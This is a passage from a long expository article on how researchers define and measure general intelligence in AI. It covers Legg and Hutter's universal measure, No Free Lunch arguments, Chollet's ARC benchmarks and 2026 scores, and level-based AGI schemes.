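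Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

### Does the score measure breadth?

Suppose there are only two environments, A with complexity 3 and B with complexity 5, so that their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125. A specialist has a value of 1 in A and 0 in B, and a generalist has a value of 0.7 in both. The specialist scores 1 × 0.125 = 0.125. The generalist scores less, at 0.7 × (0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.109.

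Another reference machine might have a shorter program for B than for A. If it swaps the two complexities, the ranking reverses:

| Complexity of A | Complexity of B | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.109 |

The agents behave identically in both rows. The specialist succeeds in one environment and the generalist does fairly well in two, so a measure of breadth alone would rank them the same way both times. Universal intelligence measures weighted success, so competence in another environment always adds to the score, but excellence in one heavily weighted environment can add more.

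This is also true of the full formula. The weights sum to at most 1, so some finite list of environments holds all but a millionth of the total weight. An agent that failed everywhere outside that list would lose at most a millionth of a point. The list might be so long that such an agent would still be extraordinarily versatile. But the formula ranks Deep Blue low partly because chess takes a long program to describe. On a reference machine with chess built in as a one-bit program, chess would have a weight of one half.

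Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine can change the ranking. Any general-purpose computer can imitate another by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. That hardly matters for a complexity of a million bits, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected changing machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

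### The No Free Lunch theorem

If all problems counted equally, no method of learning would be better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search in 1997 and called the result a No Free Lunch theorem. In their setting, a problem assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points, and an algorithm looks for good values by trying one point after another. If all possible problems are equally probable, any two algorithms that never try the same point twice have the same expected performance after any given number of tries, on any measure that depends only on the values found.

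A related theorem covers learning from examples. If all possible problems are equally likely and the method of scoring errors meets common conditions, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a coin or nothing, and all eight possible arrangements are equally probable. A learner opens two boxes and finds a coin in each. Two arrangements remain, one with a coin in the third box and one without, so "coin" and "empty" are equally good guesses. With a hundred boxes, the chances would still be even after 99 coins in a row.

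Scientists often choose between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that always keeping the worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore seems to rule out a general learner, since any method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others, by the same total amount. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, cite the theorem when they call the universal definition infeasible.

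Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because they do not treat all environments as equally probable. In the example with a hundred boxes, "every box has a coin" is a simpler arrangement than "every box except the last has a coin". If the exception makes the program five bits longer, the second arrangement is 32 times less probable, so a learner that has found 99 coins should expect another.

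The equal weighting is also less neutral than it looks. Almost all possible assignments of values to points have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so a learner given one drawn uniformly at random usually has nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls equal weighting absurd for real situations. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and neural networks have built-in biases that suit it.

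The exact condition for the theorem is a little broader than equal probability. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* explains that researchers have worked out which sets of problems and which unequal probabilities still make all search algorithms perform equally well on average. In the boxes example, the theorem holds if the probability of an arrangement depends only on the number of coins, not on where they are. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

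Wolpert objects that the reply based on simplicity just assumes a different distribution, though he does not claim that all problems are equally probable in the real world. He also proves a version of the theorem that compares algorithms across all possible distributions, and again no algorithm does better than another on average. Somebody who recommends a learning method therefore has to argue that it suits the actual distribution of problems, not just that some problems are more probable than others.

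The reply refutes the claim that general learning is impossible, but it makes the measure depend on an assumption about which environments matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind that assumption.

Favouring simplicity also helps less with some tasks than with others. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave simpler search problems more weight and judged algorithms by how many tries they need to find the highest value. They proved that some algorithms do better than others, but that under weak assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than random search. A problem can be easy to describe and still hard to search. If exactly one of a million numbered boxes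 contains a coin, and that box's number has a short description, opening empty boxes gives little hint of where the coin is.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a No Free Lunch result limiting every computable agent on their measure would suggest that their definition was too broad, but they knew of no such result. The No Free Lunch result on search is narrower, because it concerns one kind of task and one way of scoring it. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a No Free Lunch result for a version of the measure restricted to finite machines, and showed that the original measure is unbiased only if the choice of reference machine is restricted.

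### When the reference machine is badly chosen

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much damage a bad choice of prior can do. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter take any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that looks normal while the agent keeps to that behaviour. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment stops giving rewards forever, an outcome they call hell.

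Some reference machines have a very short program for this environment, so an AIXI based on one of them assigns hell a high probability. Leike and Hutter can set the weights so that AIXI expects a reward of less than 0.01 from acting. It will then remain inactive for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. While it does nothing, it observes the same things whether or not acting would lead to hell, so experience does not correct its mistake.

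An AIXI with such a prior can score almost as low as possible on a measure based on an ordinary reference machine. The measure can also go wrong, because every computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Hutter, who helped create both AIXI and the measure, concluded with Leike that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

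Prediction does not have this weakness. If a system only has to predict the next symbol in a computable sequence, changing the reference machine changes the limit on its errors by a constant. A predictor sees the correct symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

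A defender can answer that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural. But it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude the bad machines. For the threshold of 0.01, the bad machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the favoured behaviour, which is short when that behaviour is "do nothing".

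Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failure to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more, and over time its average performance approaches the best available, whatever reference machine is used. But it has to take actions that are probably very harmful or dangerous by its own estimates. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once it is stuck, even the best available performance may be close to zero.

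### Attempts at a computable test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, because the calculation requires the length of the shortest program for each environment. A person may keep finding shorter programs but can't, in general, prove that one of them is the shortest. This is because some candidate programs run forever without producing an answer, and no procedure can identify all of them.

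Legg and Hutter compare testing for intelligence with testing for randomness. No test can prove that a sequence has no pattern, but statisticians can check for many patterns and treat a sequence that passes as random for practical purposes. In the same way, a tester could generate random programs, use each as an environment, and combine an agent's results. To make complexity computable, the tester could count a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for a billion years would no longer count as simple.

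José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses a measure of this kind. It asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters whose complexity he has calculated. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with "m". The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with "g", because it alternates between the series "a, z, y, x" and "a, c, e, g". Each item has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which also makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. When people took the test, the results looked reasonable. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test. Their main criticism was that the test is passive, since a person can complete a sequence without exploring or planning.

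In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness later worked on a computable version of the measure for agents that act. Any such version requires choosing a reference machine, a method for selecting environments and a limit on running time, so its results depend on those choices as well as on the agent.

The original definition sets no limit on computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) consider the lack of resource limits a weakness when the definition is used as a guide to real systems. François Chollet objects separately that the measure ignores how much an agent knew before the test.

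### Generality relative to a distribution

In January 2026 Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that no one can say whether a system is general without specifying how probable each task is. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a scoring method, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. One of his conditions, breadth, requires the system to succeed on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

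Suppose the required share is 95 percent and a system meets it. Majumdar picks any task the system fails and moves slightly more than 5 percent of the probability onto it. The system has not changed, but it now fails too often to count as general. He says arbitrarily small shifts can have this effect, but his proof requires a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller shift could be enough if the system is already close to that limit.

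The argument is valid, but it applies to almost any kind of competence. A doctor who successfully treats 95 percent of her patients would also fall below that standard if enough of them had the one disease she could not treat. We can still call her a good doctor, as long as we know roughly which patients she is likely to see.

Legg and Hutter already do what Majumdar asks, because their formula specifies the weight of every environment once a reference machine is chosen. They also have a reason to weight environments by simplicity. For any computable distribution, the simplicity weighting gives each environment at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. An agent that scores close enough to the maximum under the simplicity weighting will therefore also do well under that distribution. Everitt and colleagues cite this property, called dominance, as one reason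 to use the weighting. In practice the guarantee can be very weak. If a distribution takes 100 bits to describe, the fraction may be around 2<sup>−100</sup>, and only an almost perfect agent would benefit.

The strongest answer to Majumdar is to accept that generality is relative and report the range of distributions under which a system does well. In the example with two environments, the generalist's expected score is 0.7 however the probability is divided, while the specialist's equals the probability of A. The generalist therefore does better whenever A has a probability below 70 percent. This result specifies the tasks and the range of distributions, and it holds for any reference machine. It also measures breadth more directly than a single score does, since a system with wider abilities will outperform its rivals under more distributions.

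## Generality as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A system's skill depends on what it knew beforehand and how much it practised, so a developer with unlimited supplies of either can give a system any level of skill. Chollet therefore thinks Legg and Hutter leave out what matters, because they would give the highest score to a complete table of answers however it was made.

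### Two ways to buy skill

An engineer can work out how to answer an IQ test question and write the method as a program. The program then gets such questions right, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper that record the proof of a theorem. Critics of symbolic AI had made much the same complaint.

Chollet extends the complaint to machine learning, because data can also produce skill. A program could store every situation it meets along with a good response, then handle a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, it could do well at any video game. More recordings would fill the gaps between stored situations, but they wouldn't improve how the program handles a situation that resembles none of them.

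Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the team game Dota 2 after learning from 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

A person's skill is good evidence of intelligence. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Deep Blue's skill is not the same kind of evidence, because it did not learn chess as a person does. Chollet accepts measuring skill when skill is all that people want, as with a machine whose only job is to play chess, but he objects to treating such a machine as a step towards a general one.

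### What counts as new, and to whom

A photo classifier that correctly labels pictures it has never seen shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization requires cases that are new to the developer as well as to the system. If a programmer has studied the test puzzles and built in a routine for each, the program shows no developer-aware generalization by solving them, even if it has never seen them.

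Chollet also distinguishes four degrees of generalization:

- **None.** The task involves no uncertainty. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation has nothing to generalize to.
- **Local.** The system handles new cases of a familiar kind after seeing many examples, like a classifier that tells cats from dogs.
- **Broad.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
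- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met, across many domains. In 2019 the only examples Chollet knew of were living things.

He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks that fit within human experience. He places symbolic AI largely at the bottom of the scale and machine learning at the local level.

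Chollet's verdict on symbolic AI is harsher than his own definitions require. He accepts that fixed rules for classifying images, written by a programmer who has studied a sample, can generalize to images outside that sample. By that standard, MYCIN generalized locally whenever its rules fitted a patient its builders had never seen. The rule for adding bits handles every pair of numbers, but it shows no generalization and sits at the bottom of Chollet's scale because its designers left nothing about addition uncertain.

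Chollet measures generality by comparison with people because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. People can quickly find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents and ties every measurement to a chosen range of tasks, which he calls a scope.

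### The formula

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. For each task, he takes the shortest program that performs it well enough, here called the solution, and expresses three quantities as fractions of its length:

- **Priors (P)** are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits, and someone with the untrained system would need only 800 more to write it, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
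- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information in the training that the system does not yet have, added up step by step. A fast learner incurs no charge for repetitions of what it has absorbed. A slow learner incurs the charge again each time, so its total can exceed 1.
- **Generalization difficulty (GD)** is the part of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If these already supply all of the solution, GD is zero.

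The intelligence of a system over a scope is then:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the task requires, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. Each C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore gets a lower score.

With invented numbers, three systems that always reach the same skill on the same task might compare like this:

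| System | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Heavily programmed system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. The programmed system scores lowest here because it started with most of the solution and had little left to generalize.

Generalization difficulty rests on the idea that the simplest account of the past may not prepare a system for the future. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the number −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A program that had stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. That program is longer, and Chollet regards the extra length as necessary to be ready for surprises. The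 example does not show that storing more is always better, because if −0.1 had been labeled "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. People also have to choose which tasks to include and what value to give each one, and Chollet calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective. The formula counts only information, though he mentions that others might add computing power, time, energy and risk. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that it does, and offers his definition as a guide for research. To compare systems in practice, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, setting a level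 of skill, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it.

### A puzzle with its own rule

To make such comparisons possible, Chollet published his paper with a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must infer from about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids showing before and after the rule is applied. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has at most three attempts to construct the "after" grid with every cell correct.

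One of Chollet's puzzles involves a red object that moves towards a blue one. In a smaller version of it, R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and the dots are empty:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
before   after     before   after     before
.....    .....     ..R..    .....     .....
R...B    ...RB     .....    .....     .....
.....    .....     .....    ..R..     B...R
.....    .....     ..B..    ..B..     .....
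```

In each example, the red cell moves towards the blue one until they touch. This takes it three places to the right in the first example and two places down in the second. The rule "move right three or down two" also fits both examples, but it does not solve the test, where the blue cell is on the left. There the red cell moves left, so the third row of the answer is `BR...` and the other rows are empty.

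Chollet intended ARC to assume that the solver has some idea of objects, movement, contact, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He took these priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of familiar things, so schooling should give people little advantage. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them. Three people with high IQs attempted the puzzles separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

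### Why the test changed twice

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes later progress. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which further trains a neural network on the examples in the test puzzles. At the end of that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before they answer, made the breakthrough among commercial systems. Models without such reasoning still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026.

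ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025. The new version kept the grids but required deeper reasoning, so solvers might have to apply several rules in sequence or treat a shape as a symbol. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. More than 400 untrained people took part in testing. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle.

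Both versions had a weakness that follows from Chollet's own argument. Developers can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, and can repeat this until it has practised on millions. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they supplied the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour scheme. This is good evidence that ARC material was in its training, but it does not show how much of the score came from practice.

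ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different, so developers cannot get representative practice from the public set.

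The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level, the organizers divide the human baseline by the number of actions the player took, then square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count more, and each level's score has a cap.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two of each game's ten testers finished it, not that an ordinary person would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The best commercial model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the private games.

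### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, and the company found that the harness caused much of the problem. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and its output fell to a sixth.

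GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on 55 of the private games and the cost of each run. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
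|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores differ by 37 points, a gap that is hard to attribute to programmed-in skill, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. A harness from Duke University, aimed at a few public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. By contrast, Astra's adapter helped across almost the whole private set.

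The standard score therefore measured both how well Astra learned the games and how well it wrote notes for a later turn that could not see its earlier reasoning. Human testers remembered what they had just been thinking, so the adapter score is the fairer comparison with people as a measure of learning within a game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra even did better with no effort than with low effort, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into the notes it could keep.

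ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, and that one simple interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now reports both scores. Mixing them is misleading, and TNW found that its own earlier coverage had done so by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase for two months.

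With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes are also relevant to the complaint that people had to supply a symbolic program's symbols. Astra invented its own compact notation for each game, abbreviating objects, rules and planned moves. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3" for lengthening one coloured mechanism.

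ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure how much Astra had practised on similar games before the test. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience together, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions inside each game. A score near 100 percent shows that Astra learns these games very efficiently after training, but its efficiency with the training included is unknown.

### Results since September

ARC Prize's results page lists the scores below. Except for GPT-6 Astra's, the figures in the last column come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A dash means that neither source gives a figure.

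| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% | – |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% | – |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% | – |
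| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100.00% | 70.3% |

The five leading models in this table all scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the last column, although GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent with an adapter.

The foundation also holds a competition for programs that run offline on limited hardware. It announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, up from 24 percent the year before, and three other teams passed 85 percent. A team from Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent.

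*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 percent on the two public leaderboards. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, it ran an open-source language model on one graphics card for nine hours. The model tested guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices. The engineering is impressive, but some of the entry's skill came from people who knew which test they were preparing it for.

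Smaller systems score much lower, but people know more about what went into them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. By Chollet's definition, either system could be more intelligent than a commercial model with a far higher score, because it started with much less. Nobody can calculate whether this is true, but Vakde has a reason for treating ARC as a test of how little data a learner needs.

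### Adaptation under limits, and the artificial scientist

Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited computing power, tasks can arrive at any time and require a prompt answer, and new information may contradict its existing knowledge. It can therefore never be certain, so Wang judges it by whether it makes reasonable use of the knowledge and resources it has.

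His own program, NARS, attaches two numbers to each belief. If nine of the ten swans it has data on are white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If 900 of 1,000 swans are white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence rises to about 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1, so further evidence can always change the belief.

Michael Timothy Bennett, another AI researcher, also treats intelligence as adaptation. In a 2025 survey, he describes AGI as an "artificial scientist" that would have its own motives, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it knows. He thinks the main obstacles are the amounts of data and energy that learning takes. In earlier work, he argued that a learner should choose the explanation that fits the evidence and rules out the least, even if another is shorter. In his experiments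 with binary arithmetic, this method generalized between 1.1 and 5 times as often as choosing the shortest explanation.

Chollet, Bennett and Wang would not call a fixed table of answers intelligent, but they would look for different things in Astra's results. Chollet would ask how much prior knowledge and practice went into them. His formula does not include cost, which was about $340 a game for the 99.9 percent run, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Bennett counts energy as well as data, so the amount of computing matters to him. The standard harness may even be the better test under Wang's definition, because it forces the model to cope with a shortage of memory.

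Chollet, Wang and Bennett also differ on what a test could establish. Chollet wants a score for comparing two systems. Wang's definition describes the conditions a system must work under and sets no pass mark. Bennett's standard is a scientist, who has to decide which questions are worth asking. Even ARC-AGI-3 does not test that ability, because players must discover a goal that its designers have already chosen.

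### One kind of puzzle

One objection to ARC is that it tests a single narrow activity, solving small puzzles on coloured grids. Chollet himself acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established that a good score predicts success at anything else, and he worried that many of the puzzles might rely on overlapping ideas. He also recalled that Newell hoped in 1973 that work on chess would lead to broad abilities, because people use so many abilities to play it. Chess programs turned out not to need those abilities, and Chollet accepted that programs might solve ARC without them too.

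Some later results support the objection. Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved about 80 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored below 6 percent on the games. The harness may account for part of that drop, as it did for Sol. Even so, the results suggest that a system can be good at inferring a rule from examples without being good at exploring, even when both tests use coloured grids. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a similar doubt about the company Poetiq, whose system guides a language model to write and correct a program for each puzzle. An observer complained that this approach might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the broader system behind it was for general use.

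ARC's defenders can answer that the narrow format limits the advantage of prior knowledge. A test about law or cookery would reward a system for what it had read, whereas such knowledge helps little with coloured grids. The format also allows a lot of variety in the rules. ARC-AGI-3's designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. And if people can learn a game within minutes but a machine cannot, and the harness is not the cause, the machine lacks something that human learning has.

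That defence is more convincing when a system fails than when it succeeds. Chollet's formula averages over every task in the scope, which for human-like generality includes conversation, physical work and projects that last for years. ARC samples a small part of that range. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The next version of ARC, due in early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

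## Generality as the range of human abilities

ARC covers a small part of what people can do. By other researchers' definition, a machine is generally intelligent once it matches people across the whole range of human abilities.

The main reason to use people as the standard is that they are the one example of general intelligence most researchers accept, though a few deny that even people qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point. Psychologists have also tested people's memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities for more than a century, so anyone who wants to test a machine can borrow a list of abilities and ways of testing them. Nobody has to choose a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter do, or estimate how much a system knew beforehand, as Chollet's formula requires. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure does not mention people, but Legg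 has since co-written two Google DeepMind proposals that compare machines with them.

### Performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the first of those proposals, written after comparing nine existing definitions. The researchers judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so it does not have to be conscious or think like a person. They don't require physical skills, but they do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use.

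Their scheme separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The examples below are their own approximate ratings.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
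| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None at the time |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None at the time |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None at the time |

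Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy were only at the emerging level, so they called it an "Emerging AGI".

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, which matters a great deal for skills that few people have. A system might write better Python than 95 percent of all adults, most of whom cannot program, and still do worse than the typical programmer. It would then be rated an expert relative to all adults but less than competent relative to programmers.

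Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and how many a general system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people also fail at some things. They want a test that people keep adding tasks to. Testers can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. If testers keep looking and find only very unusual failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes.

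Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the division into narrow and general. To forecast a system's effects, they argue, people need to know how general it is. They propose these degrees:

- **G.0:** the system cannot do a task in any domain.
- **G.1:** it masters one task. They put AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, here.
- **G.2:** it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
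- **G.3:** it works in several domains that call for different abilities. They put ChatGPT-3.5 here.
- **G.4:** it works in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** it can do every human cognitive task.

The finer scale distinguishes a program that plays only Go from one that plays every board game, whereas Morris and colleagues would call both narrow. But the upper degrees depend on how people count domains. Suppose a system can handle law, medicine and writing, but not mathematics or science. It covers three of five domains, a majority. If someone divides mathematics and science into nine subjects, the same system covers three of twelve and drops from G.4 to G.3.

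### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI without needing a list of abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The relevant tasks are those people pay for, and the amount they pay indicates how much each task counts.

Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on results, which can potentially be measured. They mainly worry that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. These abilities may count indirectly, since a creative person can write a successful novel and an emotionally intelligent one can run a company well, but prices might not capture all of them. A system may also be able to do a job that laws or customs prevent it from doing. Morris and colleagues would count that ability,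 but a measure based on actual earnings would miss it.

Profit is an even weaker measure. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. According to press reports that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

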